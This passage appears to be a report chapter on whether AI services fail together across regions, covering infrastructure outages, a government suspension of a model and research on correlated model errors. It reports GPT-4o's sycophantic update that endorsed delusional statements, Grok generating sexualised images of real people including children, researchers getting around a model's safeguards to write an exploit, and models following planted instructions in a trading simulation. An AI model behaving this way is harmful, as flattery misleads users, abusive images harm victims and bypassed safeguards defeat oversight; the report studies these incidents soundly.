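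GPT-5 has almost closed the gap on these exams. This helps Korean users, but it may also make the remaining failures more uniform. When a model handles every language equally well, its mistakes are more likely to come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning that speakers of all languages face.

A model that reads Korean perfectly might still refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Korean than in English, and exam scores would not show the difference because they measure ability. To measure it, testers have to give the same model the same requests in each language and have fluent speakers judge the answers. Two languages can have equal failure rates even when different requests fail in each, so testers also have to publish which requests failed as well as how many.

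### One model on three kinds of hardware

Copies with identical weights can also fail differently because of the machines that run them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. It sells access directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and it aims for equal quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure around the model that made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

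One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers Anthropic had set up for unusually long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share reached 16%. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

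The second fault was a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on the Google chips used by Anthropic's direct service. It caused models to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The fault did not affect customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

The third fault was a defect in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Since December 2024 Anthropic had unknowingly masked the defect with a workaround for a different problem. In late August engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of that problem, and the defect began to affect responses. It appeared only with certain models and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. This fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI either.

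A customer who kept Bedrock as a backup for Anthropic's direct service would therefore have avoided the stray characters and the compiler defect, even though both services use the same weights. Like a second cloud region, such a backup protects against faults in hardware and its software, but not against a defect in the weights.

The variation also made the faults harder to detect. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so Anthropic received contradictory complaints that looked like random noise. Its benchmarks and its trial releases to small groups had missed the problem. The company corrected the routing error on 4 September, a month after it began, but the correction did not reach Bedrock until 18 September. Engineers would have noticed a total outage at once, though it would have done more harm per hour.

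Anthropic reports these rates by platform, not by country, and customers anywhere can use any of the three platforms. The case is good evidence that identical weights can fail at different rates on different platforms, but weaker evidence that failures would differ by region.

### A shared design and a local power cut

A failure of Waymo's driverless taxis had a much clearer regional boundary. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city, and numerous Waymo cars stopped in the street. The power failure at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

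Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

If staff can answer 100 confirmation requests a minute and 120 arrive, the backlog reaches 1,200 after an hour, and a car that asks then waits 12 minutes. If only 90 arrive each minute, almost no cars wait. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. Those successes were poor evidence that it would work in a large one, because the design failed only when requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals but did not all depend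 on one queue.

The jam also made recovery harder. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending the service, and the cars were back on the roads the next afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). The trigger was a local power cut, so cities with the same cars that still had power saw no comparable surge. In response, Waymo updated its whole fleet to give cars information about power cuts, which also protects cities that have not yet had this failure.

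### One capability under many laws

Harmful behaviour by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was widespread from the start, but restrictions came country by country. From December 2025, users found that they could upload photographs of real people and have Grok "undress" them. Grok produced thousands of such images an hour, some of children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), a commentary that argues for international coordination.

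Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and India demanded compliance reports. xAI then blocked Grok from creating sexualised deepfakes in jurisdictions where they were illegal, but not elsewhere.

A person in Jakarta and a person in a country without such a law could get different results from the same service. The block restricted what users in each country could do with Grok, but the victims might live anywhere. A ban in Malaysia does not stop someone abroad from uploading a photograph of a Malaysian. Restrictions by country work better when the harm is limited to the user, as with bad medical advice, than when one user can harm people in other countries.

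Just Security concludes that the technology worked as designed, so the Grok case differs from Waymo's backlog and Anthropic's compiler defect. But it shows that a provider can vary a shared service by country after a harm has become public. A provider could presumably contain an accidental fault the same way, if someone has noticed the fault and the provider can switch off the faulty part locally.

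### Local, worldwide and update triggers

A failure can have a local trigger, such as a power cut in one city or a phrase in one language. The first failure can then serve as a warning for other regions, but only if the provider recognises that they have the same defect.

Worldwide triggers include calendar dates, questions that people everywhere ask after a major news event, and harmful ways of using a chatbot that users copy from one another online, as happened with Grok. A copied technique may take days to become popular in every country, which leaves some time for a warning.

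An update can trigger an existing defect, as happened when Anthropic removed the compiler workaround. The provider has some control over how widely this happens, because it decides who receives the update and when. An update sent to one region can trigger the defect only there, while one sent to everyone at once can trigger it worldwide.

The chance that every region fails depends heavily on whether a defect's trigger is local or worldwide. Suppose a shared model has a 10% chance each year of containing a serious defect. If the trigger is local and each of five regions independently has a 10% chance of meeting it that year, all five fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1⁵, or one in a million. If the trigger is worldwide, all five fail with probability 0.1. Even if only one defect in twenty has a worldwide trigger, all five regions fail together about one year in 200, and defects with local triggers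 contribute almost nothing to that figure.

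## What have outages and faulty updates shown?

On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file worldwide to Falcon, its security program that watches computers for signs of attack. The file triggered a latent defect in Falcon, and Windows machines in many countries crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests because Falcon's customers are mostly large organisations that other people depend on.

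### A latent defect in security software

CrowdStrike introduced the defect on 28 February 2024, nearly five months before the faulty update, in a version of Falcon that could use a new kind of detection rule. Each rule could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm while the 21st condition was a wildcard, which accepts anything, because Falcon then never looked for a 21st value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard there, and so did the four rules it sent out in March and April. One of the two rules it sent on 19 July set a real condition instead, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

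CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated detection rules as data rather than code, and sent them to everyone at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. Staying a version behind therefore didn't protect customers running version 7.11, the February release, or later. CrowdStrike has since begun to release its rules in stages as well.

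Each machine received the file directly from CrowdStrike. The crashes therefore had a common cause and, unlike the NotPetya attack of 2017, did not spread from one computer to another.

Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were off or disconnected throughout the 78 minutes. The file went out just after midnight in New York, just after 5 a.m. in London and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so office computers that staff switch off overnight were more likely to be spared in the Americas and Europe than in Australia. Servers run all night and didn't get this protection. The regional difference was a matter of luck, because a release ten hours later would have arrived during working hours in the Americas and around midnight in Sydney.

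Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair machines that had already crashed, because a computer must start up and connect before it can download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine in case it fetched the corrected file in time, and otherwise to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essentials. Staff had to do this on every computer unless their organisation could automate the steps, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 29 July, the number of machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

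CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, but some customers took up to ten days to recover. During that time, technicians in every affected country had to make the same repair, so presumably few were free to help abroad.

### One policy, copied everywhere within seconds

Google Cloud's failure of 12 June 2025 also came from data that reached every region at once after the code had gone out in stages. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks the customer's permissions and quota. Each cloud region runs its own copy of the program with its own database. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released it one region at a time. The release went smoothly because the faulty code would run only when a certain kind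 of policy change reached it, and none did during the release.

Such a change arrived two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, with some fields left blank by mistake. Because quotas apply worldwide, the databases copied the new policy to every cloud region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle blank fields, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. In *Google's Distributed Monolith*, a personal blog post, Zhiyan counts 42 cloud regions and argues that for purposes of failure they amounted to one. That seems right for this incident, since a customer with a backup in a second Google cloud region would have found the same crash there.

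The blank policy was a common cause of the crashes, although this was close to a case of spreading failure. The policy was passed from place to place, but each copy of Service Control crashed because it read the policy in its own database, and would have crashed even if all the others had survived. Copying the policy more slowly would still have helped, as it would against spreading failure, and Google promised to roll out such data in stages in future.

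Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built an off switch for the new check and used it in every cloud region within 40 minutes. Both the failure and the repair were fast because Google could change all its cloud regions from one place. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could no longer reach the machines it had crashed.

Smaller cloud regions recovered first. In Iowa, one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Services built on the cloud platform took longer still. Ventrata, whose customers had trouble taking orders and payments online, reported full recovery about four hours after the failure began.

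The failure also affected Google's public status page, which depended on the same infrastructure, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud too and could not see what was wrong. For one region to help another, the system must first detect which regions are down, and a shared fault can disable the monitoring needed to do that.

Google's Gemini models had a failure of this type on 27 February 2026. All the versions that Google sells through its cloud rely on one safety filter. Google Cloud (2026) attributes nearly two hours of errors to a change in the filter's settings, which caused certain requests to disrupt the filter and reduce its capacity. Seven models failed together, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. A company that kept an older version as a backup for a newer one was not protected, because both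 versions used the same filter despite having different weights.

The errors affected cloud regions in the United States, Montréal and São Paulo, and an address that accepts requests from anywhere in the world. Google listed no European or Asian region as affected, so customers who sent requests directly to one probably saw no errors. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old settings. It helped that the broken filter returned error messages instead of silently letting every request through.

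### A fault of behaviour

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it excessively eager to please, although no server failed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

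OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. By the next day it had restored the old version for free users, with paying users to follow. OpenAI therefore served the faulty version for three days before starting to withdraw it, whereas Google's engineers had found their fault in ten minutes. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts OpenAI's user base at 500 million people worldwide.

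Behaviour is harder to monitor than availability, because a flattering answer arrives on time and without an error code, and the user may well like it. Users' approval had helped cause this fault. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" ratings, so those ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem. *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (FXStreet, 2025) reports that some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the release, but the company went ahead.

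The update did not affect people who used other chatbots, and probably did not affect many developers, since ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good engineering report on an outage, except that the incident was a bug in an AI's personality. The comparison fits the cause and the repair, which was to restore the old version, but it fits the harm less well. When a server recovers, its users can resume what they were doing, but restoring an older model does not undo a decision someone made on the newer one's advice.

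OpenAI published no breakdown by country, so nobody outside the company can say whether the harm was spread evenly across countries. The faulty version was the same everywhere, but it caused harm in conversations where flattery was dangerous, and those happen in every country at all times. It harmed many individuals separately across the world, but no region lost essential functions. The same three days of undetected bad advice would have mattered more if the users had been grid operators.

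### Withdrawal by decision

A government order can also remove a model from every region. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an order from the US government under export control rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

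Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide. xAI was able to restrict Grok's image editing country by country because the relevant laws applied to places. A similar block would not have satisfied this order, because a user's location does not establish their nationality.

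The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic disputed that this was serious, reporting that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including several much less capable ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter contained no details to check it against. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

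Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

That is far longer than any of the outages described so far, although the model still worked. The disruption was milder than the length suggests, because Anthropic's other models remained available and customers could switch to them. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few institutions can have come to depend on it. But Greenberg Traurig points out that some business software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for two years would be more disruptive.

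Decisions can also cut off service in a single country. After the sanctions of 2022, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM restricted or ended their cloud services in Russia, while other countries kept theirs. InfoQ's *When a Cloud Region Fails* reports that engineers there had planned for moving their systems voluntarily, not for a forced exit. Copying data abroad became legally doubtful before it became technically impossible, and a backup in another region is of little use if the law forbids people to access it.

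### Failures that began in one place

In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia interrupted services in many countries. Amazon's automation had left the network address of a widely used database service blank, so programs could not find it. Amazon's data centres on other continents kept running, but services there failed because some part of them, or of a supplier's system, depended on Virginia. InfoQ warns that login services and the systems that issue security certificates often appear to be available everywhere but run in a single cloud region. A European company that keeps all its data in Frankfurt but checks passwords in America can therefore be unable to log users in during an American outage.

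The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 showed the opposite pattern. They caused little disruption far away but disabled several sites that Amazon had meant to fail separately. Dividing a cloud region into zones protects against accidents such as fires and floods, which strike one site independently of the others, but an attacker can deliberately target all of them. InfoQ notes that war can also damage the power grid and cables that several zones share, and keep repair staff away.

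A power failure in London on 20 October 2026 is easier to follow because Google Cloud published a minute-by-minute account. The building had two power feeds, batteries for about five minutes, and diesel generators. Engineers had disconnected one feed for repairs when a fault in an underground cable cut the other. The generators should have started automatically, but the controller's sensors were on the supply side of the open switch, where the disconnected feed still had voltage. The controller therefore registered a healthy supply and never sent the start signal. The standby controller ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so it didn't send the signal either.

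When a building that housed one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region went offline, customers' systems moved their work to the other two zones and used up the spare capacity there. Some customers had prepared for the loss of a zone, but their backup systems would not start. Most services had recovered after 6 hours and 8 minutes. As far as Google reported, the problems did not spread beyond the London region.

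The cause may not be confined to London. Google promised to check the controllers at its other sites with similar equipment around the world. If any have the same flaw, it is a latent defect with a local trigger, because it causes harm only when one feed fails while engineers have the other disconnected. Two sites are unlikely to meet that condition on the same day by chance.

A fire in Delhi in June 2026 had still milder effects. It forced an emergency shutdown of some of Google's network equipment, and connections from Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai were slower at times for more than two weeks. Google rerouted traffic and added capacity in Chennai. This is how regional independence is supposed to work. When one place loses equipment, others carry its load and users notice a delay.

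### Three outages on one morning

Somebody eventually identified a cause for each of these events, but nobody has publicly established whether the failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 were connected. The three services failed within about 90 minutes of one another. The times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which both relied on the companies' status pages.

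| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | by 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | about 14:43 | about 15:17 | A routing error |

Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its machines. Anthropic rents capacity at the Memphis site. This suggests that the Claude and Grok outages had a common cause, but neither company has confirmed one. OpenAI's routing error looks unrelated. Amazon, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare showed no major incidents at the time, which makes it less likely that a failure at a large supplier caused all three outages. Users also complained about Gemini, but Google acknowledged no fault.

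Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. How unusual depends on how often each one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each has 50 two-hour outages a year, occurring independently and at random times.

Two outages overlap if they start less than two hours apart, in either order. Each outage of the first service therefore has a four-hour window in which an outage of the second would overlap it. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of overlaps is

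50 × 50 × 4 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 a year.

An overlap between two such services is thus an ordinary event, and by itself almost no evidence of a common cause.

For three services, all the outages must start within two hours of one another. Measure the start times of the second and third outages from the start of the first. Each must lie between two hours before and two hours after, which gives a square of 4 × 4 = 16 square hours. Removing the two corners where the second and third are more than two hours apart leaves 12. The expected number of triple overlaps is

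50 × 50 × 50 × 12 / 8,760² ≈ 0.02 a year,

or about one in 50 years. Using the actual lengths of the three outages on 3 September instead of two hours each gives about one in 45 years, so the choice of two hours matters little here.

The other assumptions matter a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Years between triple overlaps |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| 25 outages a year for each service | 409 |
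| 100 outages a year for each service | 6.4 |
| All outages fall in the same third of the week | 5.7 |
| Any three of five services would have attracted notice | 5.1 |

The last row is there because nobody chose these three services in advance. Five well-known chatbots make ten possible trios, and journalists would have reported on any of them.

The row above it concerns working hours. All three outages began on a Thursday between 9:23 and 10:43 a.m. in New York, when many Americans were starting work. Engineers probably make most of their changes during the working day, which would concentrate outages in those hours even if the companies had nothing else in common. The basic calculation ignores this, and it also assumes that working-hours load is not a common cause. If a surge of users on a busy morning can push several services beyond their capacity, their failures are correlated even though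 they share no machines, suppliers or code. Combining the last two rows would give nearly two triple overlaps a year, which seems too many for an event that reporters found unusual. The figure of one in 50 years therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and the true rate of coincidence could easily be ten times higher.

The start times are more informative than the overlap. Claude and Grok began to fail about seven minutes apart. Two independent services with 50 outages a year each would start to fail that close together about once in 15 years, or once in five if all outages fell in the same third of the week. Whether a common cause is more likely than coincidence depends on how often Memphis outages disable both services. If that happens every year or two, a common cause is several times more likely, but if it happens once in a century, coincidence is the better explanation. SpaceXAI's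 statement that an outage occurred there that day and affected partners makes a common cause considerably more plausible.

The order of the failures is uncertain because status pages give approximate times. CircleID describes Grok's failure as the earliest confirmed one, but by the times it quotes, Claude failed first. Claude also runs on Amazon's and Google's chips at other sites, so the loss of Memphis would not stop it altogether, but it could well produce the higher error rates that Anthropic reported if the remaining sites couldn't take over the work.

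ChatGPT's failure came more than an hour later and had a separate explanation. Once Claude and Grok were both down, an independent ChatGPT outage of 34 minutes had about a 2% chance of overlapping with theirs, which is low but not very surprising. People who could not reach Claude or Grok may also have turned to ChatGPT and added to its load, much as customers in London filled the neighbouring zones, though OpenAI did not mention this. On the public evidence, it is most likely that Claude and Grok shared a failure and that ChatGPT's outage was a coincidence, but there is real doubt about both.

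### Undisclosed computing sites

The doubt persists because the companies have not published facts that they almost certainly know. SpaceXAI did not name the partners it apologised to, and Anthropic did not say whether an outside supplier provided the infrastructure that failed. Knowing the minute at which Memphis lost capacity, and whether the Claude requests that failed were the ones sent there, would largely settle the matter.

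Customers need this information before an outage as well. A hospital that uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup might reasonably expect the two models to fail independently, because competing companies make them. If both depend on the same buildings in Memphis, which the hospital cannot tell from the product names, a power cut there could disable both.

The companies have some reason for discretion, since rental contracts may be confidential and, after the strikes in the Gulf, nobody will want to publish a list of the buildings that several AI services depend on. They could identify shared sites to a regulator in confidence, or tell large customers only whether two services share a site. CircleID notes that for a customer, separate failures in the same few hours can be as disruptive as a shared one. But the difference matters a lot for estimating risk, because two unrelated outages may not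 start within minutes of each other again for a decade, while a shared site can disable both services every time it fails.

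## Do AI models from different companies and countries fail together?

A region can stop depending on a foreign provider's servers and updates by running its own model. But this protects it against defects in the foreign model only if its own model works in the cases where the foreign one fails. Suppose each model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases. If the mistakes are independent, both models fail in one case in 10,000. If the region's model also fails in half the cases where the foreign model does, both fail in one case in 200, which is still half the failure rate of using the foreign model everywhere.

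Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that programs written separately can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, since some inputs are hard for everyone. AI developers probably work less independently than those programmers did. They use similar designs and train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on answers from another company's model. We should therefore expect some shared failures, and researchers have begun to measure how many there are.

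### The same wrong answers

The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a comparison run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

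HELM questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much a pair's characteristics add to this agreement:

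| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if one company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

Accuracy matters much more than having the same developer on HELM, while the developer and the architecture (the general design of the network) matter more on Hugging Face. But neither explains most of the agreement. Two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, still agree about 40% of the time when both are wrong, three times the chance rate.

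Some models from different companies make nearly identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. The answers alone can't prove a common origin, but a customer who bought one model as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

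More accurate models may be more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, yet still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 10 of them, while two strong models are both wrong on 6 and give the same wrong answer on 5. The rate of agreement when both are wrong rises from 50% to 83%, but the number of shared wrong answers halves.

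Two regions can fail together even if their models give different wrong answers, as when hospitals in each region give patients a different wrong dose. Identical errors are especially harmful when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had the best models from several companies grade the other models. Each grader overrated the models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A region that used a foreign model to check its own would miss the mistakes the two models share.

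A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues bears more directly on whether every region fails. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used the same model's ranking, 75% would get none. With a different model at each firm, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with a shared model but far more than if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't a pure measure of error.

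### Adjusting for accuracy and for tempting answers

Raw agreement says little about good models. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, however differently they work. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

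similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity score is 0 if two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated and every wrong option were equally likely, they would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they are actually both right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8, their observed agreement is 80% and their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

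Kim and colleagues explain that the full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The pattern appears with two different measures, so it is less likely to be an artefact of either.

Models rarely choose all wrong options equally often, though. If nearly every model that misses a question picks option B, two models that both pick B need not be especially alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou correct for this one question at a time. Their expected figure assumes that the questions one model misses are unrelated to those the other misses, and that when both miss a question, they agree as often as the other models in the sample do on that question. This is a good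 way to find unusually similar pairs, but it discounts agreement on common wrong answers. That agreement matters for regional failure because a wrong answer that every model tends to give could harm every region.

### Predicting joint failure from ordinary writing

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which models fail together without knowing anything about how companies built them. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the texts with a file-compression program. Such programs shorten a text by exploiting its regularities, so if two texts have regularities in common, compressing them together saves extra space. The distance between two answers is

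(compressed size of both together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size.

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If they had nothing in common, they would take 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

Part of this distance reflects only which characters a model uses and how often. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, which destroys their order but keeps their frequencies. They then measured how much of the distance they could predict from the shuffled texts. They treat the remainder as a sign of differences in the process that generates the text.

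The researchers then gave the models ten separate sets of test questions. Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less often, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets but clearly different from zero on only four. It is modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation that remains after those allowances.

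On a scale where 0 is chance, joint failure fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing to 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. Joint failure barely varied with similarity in meaning, at 0.141 for the pairs whose replies were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Comparing the substance of two models' replies to the same open questions would therefore be a poor way to choose a backup.

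The result depends heavily on the shuffling step. Before shuffling, greater distance between models was associated with slightly more joint failure, and the relationship reversed only afterwards. Tieman and Markou have a reasonable explanation, but other researchers should repeat the test on new models before anyone relies on the result to buy a backup. The experiment also did not test whether a system built from distant models fails less.

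### Markets and forecasts

If models become more alike as they become more accurate, using models from different companies may protect less against shared failures each year. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue this most strongly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. This left the model's response to everything else, such as recent trends and analysts' opinions. These responses were more strongly correlated between models that ranked higher on general, rather than financial, tests. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

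The evidence for this is weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, and at most four of those pairs had both models from the same company, so the comparison could easily have missed a real company effect. Kim and colleagues had thousands of pairs and did find one. Each model also belongs to six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and one unusual model could shift the whole result. Most of the seven were small, cheap models, so "capable" here means capable compared with the rest of the group. The link between capability and similar errors is more credible than the claim about companies, because Kim and Goel also found it in other data.

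Ross and colleagues also estimated how much averaging over many such models would help. The leftover responses of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were included. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Under the formula for the effective number of independent systems, even an unlimited number of these models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

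They then simulated a market in which one model at a time traded alongside traders who acted at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. Then every AI trader received eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, pricing errors in an all-AI market reached five to seven times those in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a version of Google's Gemini.

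Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so this part of the experiment can't show how models from different companies behave together. But the same false information misled models from both Anthropic and Google. The comments included an instruction to act on the lower estimate, so some of the failure may have been obedience rather than bad judgement. The result suggests that a region using a different model from other regions could still fail alongside them if all the models read the same false report.

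*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single forecaster with some random variation.

That figure overstates how much the models fail together. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models face the same outcomes, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts don't. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, and half the events happen. The outcome, which is part of both errors, has a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, they add a variance of 0.04 to that forecaster's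 errors. The correlation between the two sets of errors is then 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure. A fairer test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points. They did so most on the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, though with only five topics this could be luck. If models learn this bias from human writing, a region that trained its own model on similar writing would probably reproduce it.

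Staff who had absorbed a model's errors would be a poor substitute for it when it fails. Spiro tested whether models had influenced human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than these models. The finding is mildly reassuring about experts but provides little evidence about ordinary staff.

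### Common ancestors

Two models can also resemble each other because one was derived from the other, or both from a third. A developer may take the downloadable weights of an existing *base model* and train them further, or use *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. A company can do both, so a model may start from one developer's weights and get much of its later training from another developer's model.

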